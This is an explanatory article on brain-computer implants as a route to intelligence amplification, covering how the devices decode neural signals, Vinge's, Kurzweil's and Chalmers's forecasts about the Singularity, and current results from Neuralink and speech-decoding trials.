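# Raising Human Intelligence with Brain Implants, and What It Means for the Singularity and the Long-Run Future

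## What does it mean to raise intelligence with a brain implant?

A brain implant is a device placed in or on the brain that records from nerve cells, stimulates them, or both. Surgeons now fit implants in people with serious medical conditions such as paralysis, Parkinson's disease or epilepsy. Since the 1990s, some writers and engineers have proposed also putting them in healthy people to make them more intelligent. The proposal is one form of intelligence amplification, which means raising people's intellectual abilities through tools, biology or implants rather than building a separate machine mind. Much of the interest in the proposal comes from worries about artificial intelligence (AI). Some supporters think enhanced people could keep pace with AI or keep control of it, while some critics think enhanced people would themselves be dangerous.

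People use "more intelligent" to describe what someone would become with an implant that let them type faster, or with one that let them follow a proof they could not follow before. Much of the disagreement about implants comes from switching between these two meanings.

### How an implant reads and writes

A resting neuron keeps a balance of sodium and potassium ions across its membrane, which leaves a small voltage between inside and outside. When signals from other cells push that voltage past a threshold, the balance briefly reverses and an electrical pulse, called an action potential or "spike", travels along the cell's fibre. "When the brain talks directly to the computer" (translated title), a Bengali popular-science article in Bigganchinta, explains the use of an implant with the example of spinal injury. The motor cortex, the region that controls movement, still produces the signal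 to move a hand, but the signal cannot get past the damaged cord. Electrodes in the cortex can pick up the signal there, so it doesn't have to travel through the cord.

An electrode close to a neuron picks up the voltage change, or spike, when the neuron fires. Software then sorts the spikes to work out which cell each one came from (Gordon and Seth, 2024, *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*). Electrode grids on the surface of the brain cover a wider area but cannot pick out single cells. Many electrodes can also stimulate the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Recording is called "reading" and stimulation is called "writing", and each independent site where a device does either is a channel.

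Software has to decode the recorded spikes before a computer can use them. Typically, the user repeatedly tries to make a known movement or say a known word while a machine-learning model learns which patterns of activity go with which attempt. The model has to learn each person's patterns separately. It needs enough examples, but it doesn't need a theory of how the brain produces speech, which is a large part of why decoding has gone so well while the brain is still so poorly understood.

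Brain implants sample a tiny fraction of the cortex's neurons. Gordon and Seth put the state of the art in 2024 at around 1,000 electrodes, each detecting a few neurons, in a cortex of about 16 billion. If each electrode detects three, the implant records about one neuron in every five million.

### Four arrangements

A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is a direct link between brain activity and a computer. Here the term means an implanted one unless otherwise noted. These links differ in the direction information travels.

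*Brain to computer.* Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away muscle control. When he tries to speak, electrodes in his motor cortex pick up the neural activity, and software turns it into words on a screen, then speaks them in a synthetic copy of his old voice. According to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours.

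*Computer to brain.* *Regaining the senses of touch and movement* (de Lafuente, 2018) describes an experiment in which stimulating the cortex of a patient with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) produced natural-seeming feelings of pressure on the skin and of the arm moving. Researchers can also make such a sensation stronger or weaker by changing the size of the current, according to *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface*. Producing these sensations is still far from sending the brain a fact or a sentence.

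Some implants carry signals from the brain to a computer and back. A patient with a spinal injury controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in the motor cortex, while touch sensors in the robot's hand drove electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch. With touch added, the patient's average score on a standard test of arm function rose from 17 to 21 and the time taken fell by more than half, according to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*. Such a loop can also work without any conscious act. Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, an example in the essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), tracks brain signals associated with symptoms and adjusts its own output.

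Implants have linked one brain to another only in animals. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* (Cinel, Valeriani and Poli, 2019) describes an experiment in which electrodes recorded activity in one rat's motor cortex as it did a task. Stimulation passed that activity to a second rat, which learned to do the same task. The human versions work from outside the skull. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) linked people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see whether a falling block needed turning. Each answered by looking at one of two lights flickering at different rates, and sensors on the scalp detected which. The third person, the "receiver", could not see the gap the block had to fill. A magnetic pulse to the receiver's visual cortex produced a flash of light for "turn it" and no flash for "leave it". The senders saw what the receiver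 chose and could send a correction. Five groups got 81% of the blocks right, where guessing would give 50%.

That is a real link between brains, but the receiver only noticed a flash and knew what it stood for, and did not receive a thought. Most work in the field is similarly limited. *Direct Communication Between Brains* (Nam, Traylor and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 15 publications, of which 11 used one-way links and 13 joined a single sender to a single receiver. Some proposals for raising intelligence need a much richer connection, called prosthetic connectivity, in which artificial links carry signals between brains, or from one part of a brain to another, roughly as nerve fibres do.

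### Bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of usable information a link carries, in bits per second. One bit answers one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose someone uses the link to pick one of 32 equally likely symbols every second, without mistakes. Identifying each symbol takes five yes-or-no questions, because 2⁵ = 32, so the link carries 5 bits per second. Doubling the set to 64 symbols raises the rate only to 6 bits per second, while picking twice as fast from the original 32 raises it to 10.

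Errors reduce the amount of information transmitted. In BrainNet, a yes-or-no decision could carry at most 1 bit. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.336 bits between the receiver and the reliable sender, and 0.051 bits between the receiver and the other sender, whose messages the software was programmed to make wrong in ten of sixteen trials.

The number of bits in a message doesn't measure how valuable the message is. A typical chess position has thirty or forty legal moves, so naming the winning one takes about five bits, the same as picking a symbol in the example above, but finding that move can take a grandmaster half an hour.

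### Four senses of "smarter"

A mathematician stuck on a proof could get at least four kinds of help from an implant, some closer than others to what most people mean by intelligence.

The implant could give her *faster output*, letting her convey words, diagrams or commands more quickly than her hands and mouth allow. She would write up the proof sooner once she had it, but the implant would not help her find it.

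It could give her *faster input*, bringing in information by a route other than reading and listening. Gordon and Seth mention possible new senses for sonar, compass direction or even stock prices, and they think the brain may learn to use these fairly easily because it adapts well to unusual signals. But learning to use a new sense is different from understanding a paper in a tenth of the time. Gordon and Seth also suspect that thought has a maximum speed that no amount of bandwidth would raise.

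*Added memory or calculation* would help her more, because she could recall any known theorem and calculate without error just by thinking. She might rule out bad approaches in seconds and have attention left over for good ones. Pen and paper already help in a similar way, letting people prove harder theorems than they could without them.

*Better reasoning itself* would mean that she sees the missing idea, holds more of the problem in mind at once, or notices sooner that a promising approach fails. This sense matters most for the large claims about implants and is also the hardest to engineer. A speech decoder can learn from thousands of attempts at known words, but a volunteer can't have the right insight a thousand times on request while the electrodes record. Gordon and Seth consider a more modest goal, holding two conversations at once, and conclude that even this would probably require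 reorganising the brain's whole cognitive architecture.

Raising intelligence in one sense can affect the others. Someone who can calculate instantly, for example, may reason differently because she can try more things. But a gain in one sense does not automatically bring gains in the others, so evidence of faster output is not evidence of better reasoning.

### Consulting a language model in silence

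The hardest case for these categories is a person who silently puts questions to a language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, through an implant. Part of this already exists. A participant in a trial by Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has ALS and can no longer move or speak, but can silently say "Hey Neuralink" and state a task, which the AI agent Grok then carries out on a computer, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). This is a prototype tried with one person, and Neuralink has not published figures for its speed or reliability, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026).

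The implant handles only the outgoing half of such an exchange. Tesla North's *Neuralink to Begin Human Trials of Thought-to-Text Brain Implant in October* (2025) quotes Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, on talking to AI models "at the speed of thought"; the answers would come back through earbuds.

Suppose a healthy woman has a polished version of this. In a meeting, someone asks her a difficult question about tax law. She silently passes it on, hears the answer, and repeats it. Is she more intelligent, or better equipped?

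By the four senses, her output is somewhat faster than that of a person typing under the table. Her input is no faster, because she is listening to a voice. She has gained an enormous amount of memory and calculation. Her own reasoning is unchanged, since the model did the reasoning about tax. Erler and Müller (2025) make a similar distinction in *AI as IA*. They describe the usual view that a calculator gets us the right product without improving our mathematical ability, because it does the multiplication for us. They reserve "enhancement" for changes in how a person functions, and use a wider term, "intellectual augmentation", that also covers help like a calculator's.

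To judge whether an implant has raised a person's intelligence, it is better to ask what does the thinking while the device is on than to remove it and see what ability is left. Removal is too strict a test, because a stimulator that sharpened a person's attention would stop working once a surgeon took it out, even though it had changed how the person's brain worked while it ran.

The best argument that the implant makes the woman more intelligent comes from the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. On this view, an external object can literally be part of someone's mind if it plays the right role. Erler and Müller give Clark's conditions for this, which are that the resource is reliably available and typically used, that the person accepts what it supplies more or less automatically, and that the information is easy to get at when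 needed. An implant does well on availability and ease of access. If it meets all the conditions, the mind that answered the tax question is the woman and the model together, and that mind is certainly better at tax law than the woman alone.

The thesis is controversial, but even someone who accepts it should hesitate to conclude that the implant has made the woman more intelligent. A phone can meet the same conditions, and Erler and Müller's example is a man whose AI adviser is always with him, on a smartphone or otherwise. So if she has become more intelligent, so have a great many people with no implant, and the surgery has only made her use of the AI more discreet and a few seconds faster. Gordon and Seth think an implant's directness might make it different in kind from a phone or a notebook, at least in principle. That seems right for a device whose results arrive as part of her own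 thinking, but it is hard to see how it applies to a voice in the ear.

The condition of automatic acceptance is harder to meet, because language models make mistakes and a sensible user checks what they produce. If the woman checks the model's output carefully, the model counts less as part of her mind on Clark's conditions, but if she accepts it unchecked, she has less to do with the answer. Brad Smith, a Neuralink user with ALS, faces a version of this problem. He has used Grok to help draft his replies, and Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports the worry that this blurs what he means to say with what Grok suggests. For Smith, who cannot speak, the gain in speed may well be worth it.

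Anyone using a link of this kind is therefore more fairly described as "better equipped." Better equipment has probably done more for human thought than any change in the brain. But the user's answers improve only when the model improves, so the link gives her no way of getting ahead of it. It could even weaken her own abilities. Erler and Müller discuss the fear that people who hand over their reasoning will lose the skill through lack of practice.

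The verdict would change if the implant let her work out more for herself, say by keeping twice as many steps of an argument in mind. Gordon and Seth imagine two mathematicians who prove the same theorem, one with a cognition-boosting implant, and ask whether hers is the lesser achievement. They think the answer depends partly on whether the implant is a mere tool or is deeply integrated into her thinking. That distinction also matters when judging whether she has become a better mathematician.

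### Therapy and enhancement

Therapy restores a lost function, and enhancement takes a healthy person beyond their normal level. Everything implants have done for Harrell and Smith was intended as therapy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025), implant companies in September 2025 were testing their devices only in people whose conditions justified risky brain surgery, though Neuralink hoped to implant a device in a healthy person by 2030.

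Treatment and enhancement overlap, partly because a treatment can restore an ordinary ability by giving someone an extraordinary one. Erler and Müller point to paralysed people who can use a computer again because they operate it by thought, without moving, which people cannot normally do. They call such cases "therapeutic enhancements" and include vaccines, which protect health by conferring an immunity that people do not normally have. The same hardware can also serve both purposes. A link that lets a man with ALS give orders to an AI agent would let a healthy person do so too, and Gordon and Seth expect regulators to find the two uses very difficult to separate in practice. Other projects aim to add abilities rather than restore them. In *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to let people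 control an extra robotic limb while still moving their own limbs.

The distinction still matters a great deal when judging evidence, because a device that lets people converse slowly greatly helps someone who could only produce a few words a minute but may not help someone who can already talk.

### Terms from the argument about AI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Erler and Müller, defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He leaves open what such an intellect is made of, so a sufficiently enhanced person would count. An *intelligence explosion*, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, is a runaway process in which each system builds a more intelligent successor. The novelist and mathematician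 Vernor Vinge used the *Singularity* to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend.

For implants, the matching term is *strong amplification*, a gain large enough to put people at or beyond the level of the greatest human thinkers. An implant that turned an average student into a rather good one would be remarkable, but it would fall far short of strong amplification.

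## How did brain implants enter the argument about the Singularity?

Early proposals for making people more capable with computers did not involve surgery. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly", but he had in mind better input and output equipment and computers that many people could share. He based his case partly on a record of his own technical work in 1957, which showed that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into a common form. He once spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, then saw the answer in seconds. He argued that a computer could do this clerical work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

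Licklider admitted that his record of his own working day was thin evidence. But if a machine had taken over the whole 85%, he could have done nearly seven times as much real thinking in the same hours without reasoning any better than before. He conceded that machines would eventually outgrow the human-machine partnership and do most thinking without people. He guessed that the period before then might last fifteen years, or ten, or five hundred.

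Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, turned a similar hope into a research programme. He wanted to improve people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems through physical tools, language, working methods and training, none of which requires an implant. He doubted that native intelligence was what limited most people's intellectual work, so he thought they could gain a great deal without one. He proposed pursuing the quickest gains first, starting with tools for computer programmers, and using them to achieve the next ones. Three years later, I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion with the same feedback loop, except that in Engelbart's version people remain part of it.

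### Vinge's 1993 essay

The science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) brought direct links between brains and computers into the argument about the Singularity with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The idea came from science fiction, and Vinge cited a story he wrote in 1966 and Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" from 1962. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

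He saw four ways it could arrive. A computer could become superhumanly intelligent. A large network could "wake up" along with its users. The interface between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Any of these could lead to the Singularity, since a sufficiently enhanced person could set off the runaway as well as a machine could.

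Most people thought only of AI projects, so Vinge gave the alternative a name, intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. Someone improving a human starts with a working mind and doesn't have to work out what we are and then build a machine that is all of that, as an AI builder must.

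Vinge made a good argument for using tools to extend human intelligence, which doesn't require understanding the brain. He pointed out that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Most of the projects he recommended also paired people with computers: human-computer teams in chess tournaments, software that combines an artist's taste with a computer's graphics, and office networks that make a group more effective than its individual members. He thought the Internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else on his list.

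Vinge thought implants might provide a direct link into the brain at a low bit rate. Because people learn flexibly, surgeons might not have to choose the target neurons precisely, and the user would adapt to whichever ones they hit. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick from menus. That rate is enough for twenty error-free choices a second from a set of 32 symbols, or around 200 words a minute, faster than most people talk.

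Plugging into the optic nerve might carry about 1 megabit per second, ten thousand times as much, but engineers would need to know the fine-scale architecture of vision and place "an enormous web of electrodes with exquisite precision". Vinge thought that adding a new path to the brain, rather than using an existing one, would be vastly harder. Pushing a grid of receivers into a finished brain, he wrote, "certainly won't do it". He suggested experimenting with animal embryos instead, so that the brain would form with the grid already in place. He expected no gain in intelligence from the first years of work, but thought it might eventually produce animals with extra senses and interesting intellectual abilities.

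This counts against the claim that amplification is the easier route. We already have working brains, but we have no diagram of their wiring, and they have no ready-made place to connect an implant. To build a fast implant for an adult, engineers would have to learn much of how the brain works, which amplification was supposed to make unnecessary. The embryo proposal avoids this problem by letting the wiring form during development. But it can't help anyone already born, and a human embryo with such a grid would take decades to become a working scientist.

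Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. An implant that only moved information faster would do little to help the dog reach it. Vinge did expect strongly superhuman beings to communicate much faster than speech allows, but he was interested in how pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and how a mind could grow or shrink to fit the problem. Those abilities are closer to prosthetic connectivity than to fast access to a database.

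Vinge had hoped that amplification would be a clearly safer approach to the Singularity because people would take part in the change. In the best case, humans would become their own successors, and remembering their roots would temper any injustice. In the end, he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, and that a creature designed from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

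The comparison with a designed creature favours AI only if the designers manage to leave the aggression out. Earlier in the same essay, Vinge had named human extinction as a possible outcome and argued that neither physical confinement nor built-in rules would keep a superhuman machine safe. His worry is a good reason not to assume that enhanced people would be safe, but a much weaker reason to think that machines would be safer.

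### What Vinge changed later

In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in a later anthology, Vinge (2013, *Technological Singularity*) distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman control arrives within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or longer. He thought that people could plan for a soft takeoff but hardly for a hard one.

This gave amplification a new purpose. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) argued that it could let researchers keep up as events moved towards the runaway. It might not slow the transition, but it could mean that someone was still thinking about what was happening and had some control over it. Amplification had been mainly another way of reaching the Singularity in 1993, but it was now also a way of keeping some control over a Singularity that might come by another route. Much of the present interest in implants is in this second use.

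In the same talk, Vinge returned to the old doubt, this time as raised by his friend Mike Gannis, who warned that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and that machines might not. Vinge called the objection valid and offered two remedies. The first was to encourage public research on amplification all the more, because governments could not ban secret military research on it. The second was to let as many people as possible benefit, because he thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any one human.

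These remedies deal with the sinister elite better than with the baggage, because a gain that everyone shares also amplifies everyone's aggression. They also work better for kinds of amplification that spread quickly. A search engine can reach a billion people in a few years, but brain surgery spreads one patient at a time, so the first healthy people to have it would, for a while, be an elite of the kind the reviewer feared.

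In another talk five years later, Vinge (2010) was even less enthusiastic about amplification. He said many enthusiasts found it comforting because, if they were getting smarter themselves, they might be able to navigate the Singularity as people had navigated past technological revolutions. He accepted that amplification could be gradual, but he did not think extreme amplification would be especially safe if it came abruptly. He also doubted how far it could go, saying that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs". He paraphrased another novelist, David Brin, who pictured computers as a kind of extra cortex that supplied scalable processing power while the organic part supplied desires and goals. Licklider had proposed a similar division of work fifty years earlier. Vinge still claimed that people, with their near-term enhancements, could keep up with early events and perhaps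 influence them.

### Kurzweil's merger

Vinge stressed how little anyone could know about what came after the Singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was far more confident, and his account centred on implants, or something like them. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and human technology. Billions of nanobots, robots measured in millionths of a metre, would sit in the brain's capillaries, interact with nearby neurons and vastly extend human intelligence. If they worked, they would avoid the problem of placing electrodes that had troubled Vinge, because blood vessels already run throughout the brain.

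Kurzweil based his argument for the size of the gain on the growth of computing. He held that the power of information technology doubles about every year, while the capacity of a biological brain is effectively fixed. Neural implants had already brought machine intelligence into the brain, he thought, and it would go on doubling there until the nonbiological part did most of a person's thinking. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and twenty multiply it by about a million, so the biological part would soon look negligible.

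The doubling applies to computers, but Kurzweil's argument also depends on the connection between the computer and the brain. A woman might have an implant that exchanges 100 bits per second with a computer that doubles in power every year. After twenty years the computer is a million times more powerful, but the implant still exchanges 100 bits per second. Her answers will be far better, but the computer will have worked them out, as the language model did with the question about tax law. For Kurzweil to say that she is a million times more intelligent, the link must become so rich that what happens in the computer is part of her own thinking, and past improvements in computer chips are not evidence that it will.

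Kurzweil's best reply is that other technologies were also improving exponentially. He said that the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling each year, and he expected a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades. If he was right, the connection between brains and computers might have improved along with the computers.

He kept the forecast in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. According to the publisher's summary, the direct connection of brains with AI and a millionfold gain in intelligence will come in 2045, and this is the Singularity in Kurzweil's sense. He expects the first connections during the 2030s, when nanobots made from strands of DNA would link brains to the cloud, according to Noema's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*. When an interviewer on Science Friday asked whether he meant a brain-computer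 interface, he said yes. He explained that the brain's limited size stops us getting smarter, and that with the cloud attached we could think much deeper thoughts, which would appear without our typing anything.

That answer mixes two different devices. One delivers results without typing, which is faster input. In a passage quoted by Publishers Weekly, *The Singularity Is Nearer* describes the other, an interface that adds "layers of virtual neurons" to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our reasoning. If this worked, it would improve reasoning itself, which would be a clear case of strong amplification. But the living cortex would have to exchange signals with the new layers roughly as it does with itself, which is far more than any speech decoder requires.

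### Chalmers on enhancement

David Chalmers, co-author of the extended mind thesis, treated the subject more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010), published between Kurzweil's two books. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The usual route to AI+ is to build a machine of human-level intelligence and then improve it. Chalmers noted that brain enhancement could skip the first step. Enhancement might work through genes, drugs, surgery or even education, or through implants that replace or extend parts of the brain. He set the baseline at present-day humans and counted anyone whose thinking runs partly on nonbiological components as artificial, so a person whose implant made them more intelligent than any present-day human would be an AI+.

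An enhanced person might then find further enhancements that nobody else could find, and so on. For this to become an explosion, each gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design more intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and thought it was the most promising part of the argument to attack. He gave the example of a 10% gain that yields only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the total never gets much above 20%.

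The returns from enhancing a brain with implants may well shrink in this way. Chalmers expected a biological core to limit how fast such a brain could think, and he thought the brain's architecture might well limit its thinking in other ways. So he suspected that enhancement which keeps the core would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion", after which either the enhancements would replace the brain altogether or entirely new systems would overtake the enhanced brain.

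He still thought the human route had strong advantages for human self-interest, because enhanced people would share our basic values and we would better understand what we were creating. But he thought other kinds of AI research might well reach AI+ first, and that trying to deter them was probably unrealistic. He saw four possible outcomes for humans in a world that already contained AI+: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, though to match the machines they would probably have to give up their biological core in the long run.

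Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers disagree about a great deal, but all three expected the biological part to fall behind eventually. If they are right, implants can matter to the Singularity mainly by arriving early enough to influence how it goes.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Licklider's interim, in which people and computers do the main intellectual work together, has lasted about 66 years so far, almost entirely without implants.

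Vinge's predicted window for the Singularity runs until 2030. In 2010 he was still defending the dates, and defined the Singularity as the arrival of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI systems had not done that by December 2026, but they had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. If the Singularity happens by 2030, AI will almost certainly be the cause. Kurzweil's forecast that a machine would convincingly pass for human by 2029 has also held up well. According to the review in apicciano's *New Book*, it may now seem conservative. Chalmers, if anything, expected progress to be too slow. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

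The forecasts about the brain have been much less accurate. In a question-and-answer piece on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Neuroscientists still have no such models. He had expected them to enlarge the toolkit for building AI, but AI developers made most of their progress by training large networks on data, without first finding out how people think. This undoes Vinge's reason for calling amplification easier than building AI, since AI developers didn't need the understanding whose absence was supposed to hold them back. Designers of a high-bandwidth implant still need it.

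Predictions about implants have a mixed record. The more modest ones on Vinge's list have come true, or nearly. Casey Harrell, who has ALS rather than a stroke, is not confined to menus. Kurzweil went further, forecasting in Scientific American that neural implants would improve our senses, memory and thinking in the 2020s. Three years of that decade remain, but Neuralink hopes to have its first healthy recipient only by 2030, so the forecast will probably fail for healthy people.

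Kurzweil predicted that nanobots would link human brains to computers by the end of 2039. Nobody has done this yet, and for the prediction to come true, somebody would have to do it in healthy people who have other ways of using the same AI.

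## What can brain implants do today?

The most capable brain-computer interfaces read from the motor cortex and let a paralysed person move a cursor or produce words. The fastest cursor users are now as quick as people using a mouse, if Neuralink's own figures are right. The best user of a speech interface produces 56 words a minute, well under half the speed of ordinary conversation. Devices that write to the brain are much less advanced.

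### Neuralink's N1, from surgery to cursor

An accident at a lake in 2016 left Noland Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down. On 28 January 2024 he became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, the N1, which is about the size of an American quarter. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot then sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex.

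The N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each thinner than a human hair, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA* (2026). The robot can place threads to within micrometres and avoid visible blood vessels, according to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*.

The implant sends its recordings wirelessly to a computer, where software decodes the movement the user intends. Arbaugh moves a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. The second recipient, Alex, was steering a cursor less than five minutes after first connecting his implant, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update — Second Participant*.

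In the standard test of cursor control, the user hits one target after another on a grid. The score, in bits per second, rises with the number of squares and with how quickly the user hits the correct ones. Someone who hits one square a second without mistakes on a 14-by-14 grid scores about 7.6.

Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first session and later reached 8.0, while Neuralink's engineers get about 10 with a mouse, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). Another participant, Nick, passed 10 within his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The older record came from a 2017 Stanford study in which three people with wired implants scored between 1.4 and 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. After Alex's operation, Musk said he expected to beat the record by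 orders of magnitude in the coming years. Nick's score is far below that, though the limit may be how fast people can choose targets rather than the electrodes.

Scores from different grids are only roughly comparable. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) tested Casey Harrell, the man with the speech implant, using both his neural cursor and an eye tracker, a camera that follows the user's gaze. On a 14-by-14 grid, he scored 2.9 bits per second with the implant and 0.8 with the eye tracker. On a 6-by-6 grid, whose larger squares are more like big buttons on a screen, he did better with the eye tracker, scoring 2.59 compared with 1.67 for the implant.

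Implants have benefits besides speed. Brad Smith, the first Neuralink user with ALS, had an eye tracker that worked best in dark rooms, and the N1 implant let him communicate elsewhere, according to ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice*. Alex designed a mount for his implant's charger on his second day with the device. Another user, a medical student, uses his implant to study for up to 17 hours a day.

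### When the threads came loose

In the weeks after Arbaugh's surgery, some of the threads pulled out of his brain. He put the loss at 85%, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. His daily best score fell from about 8 bits per second to about 2. Arbaugh asked whether Neuralink could remove, fix or replace the implant, but its medical team preferred to avoid another brain operation and gather more information. Engineers then made the software more sensitive to the combined activity of many neurons and better at turning that activity into movement, and his score rose back to about 8.

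If Arbaugh's figure is right, about 150 electrodes did the job of 1,024, so a damaged implant can still be very useful to a patient. The result also suggests that the number of channels did not limit his cursor control. Moving a pointer around a flat screen and clicking takes little information from the brain, so success at it is weak evidence of how many channels a more demanding use would need.

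Before Alex's operation, Neuralink planned ways to reduce brain movement during surgery and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. The company reported that none of his threads retracted, but only about 39% of his electrodes were working, according to Popular Science.

### What rests on Neuralink's word

Neuralink users have typed at 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements on a keyboard, according to Tesla North. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), a journal paper, reports slower typing with a similar method. Two people, one with ALS and one with a spinal injury, typed by attempting to move their fingers. Each letter corresponded to a finger and a position (up, down or curled), according to the hospital group Mass General Brigham. The faster of the two reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, and calibration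 took as few as 30 sentences. Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon who had no part in the study, called this among the fastest results for typing from the motor cortex, in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

The figure of 40 words a minute, the cursor scores and the account of Alex's threads all come from Neuralink. Most of what is known about its trial comes from registry entries and company posts rather than peer-reviewed reports, according to *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*. There is little reason to doubt that the device works, since Arbaugh has livestreamed himself using the implant and a participant called Billy has used his to drive cars and fly aircraft in the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. But the company chooses which scores to publish, and the next patient should not expect to match the best user's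 best score.

### Turning attempted speech into words

The best evidence on speech comes from Harrell, whose results Card and colleagues published in a peer-reviewed journal. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network uses the signals to estimate how likely it is that he is trying to make each of the 39 basic sounds of American English, updating the estimate every 80 milliseconds. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on the screen as he goes, and when he stops, the system revises the whole sentence, usually in about two seconds.

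In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud. When he only mouthed the words, which tired him less, accuracy dropped to 96.5% but his speed rose to about 50.

His results in ordinary life were more mixed. Over nearly two years he produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He rated 53% of them as exactly right, corrected another 13%, and marked 26% as mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong.

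Sentence length explains part of the gap between 99% of words and 53% of sentences. Harrell's sentences averaged almost 11 words. If each word has a 96.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, an 11-word sentence has about a 68% chance of being entirely right. The rest probably comes from tiredness, long utterances, the difficulty of free conversation, and Harrell's strict marking, which counted "cat" for "cats" as a mistake. Because a language model picks the words, the errors can also come out as good English, as in a sentence about someone creating a video game for killer whales, which he marked as only mostly correct.

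Before the implant, Harrell managed 6 or 7 words a minute, either through a trained interpreter or by typing with a head-controlled mouse. The implant made him about eight times faster and helped him keep a full-time job. But these results come from one man, and wires through his skin connect his electrodes to a cart of computers. His carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the system, and he can't use it away from home.

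Decoders also generalize less well than their scores suggest. In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrode grids on the surface of the brain while two participants tried to say a phrase and make a gesture at the same time, so that an on-screen avatar could do both. One participant chose from five phrases and four gestures, the other from ten of each. Decoders trained only on speech or gesture alone did worse when the participants attempted both together, because some electrodes responded to both. Training on a mixture largely fixed the problem. But if adding a gesture to speech changes the signals this much, a decoder for something as varied as thought would need examples from a huge range of situations.

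Neuralink has its own speech trial, *VOICE*, which plans to enrol six people, according to its registry entry. The company's target is 140 words a minute, a conversational speed.

### Other designs

Electrodes inside the cortex record the clearest signals, but a surgeon has to open the skull and push them into the brain. Several groups are trying to get useful signals with less damage.

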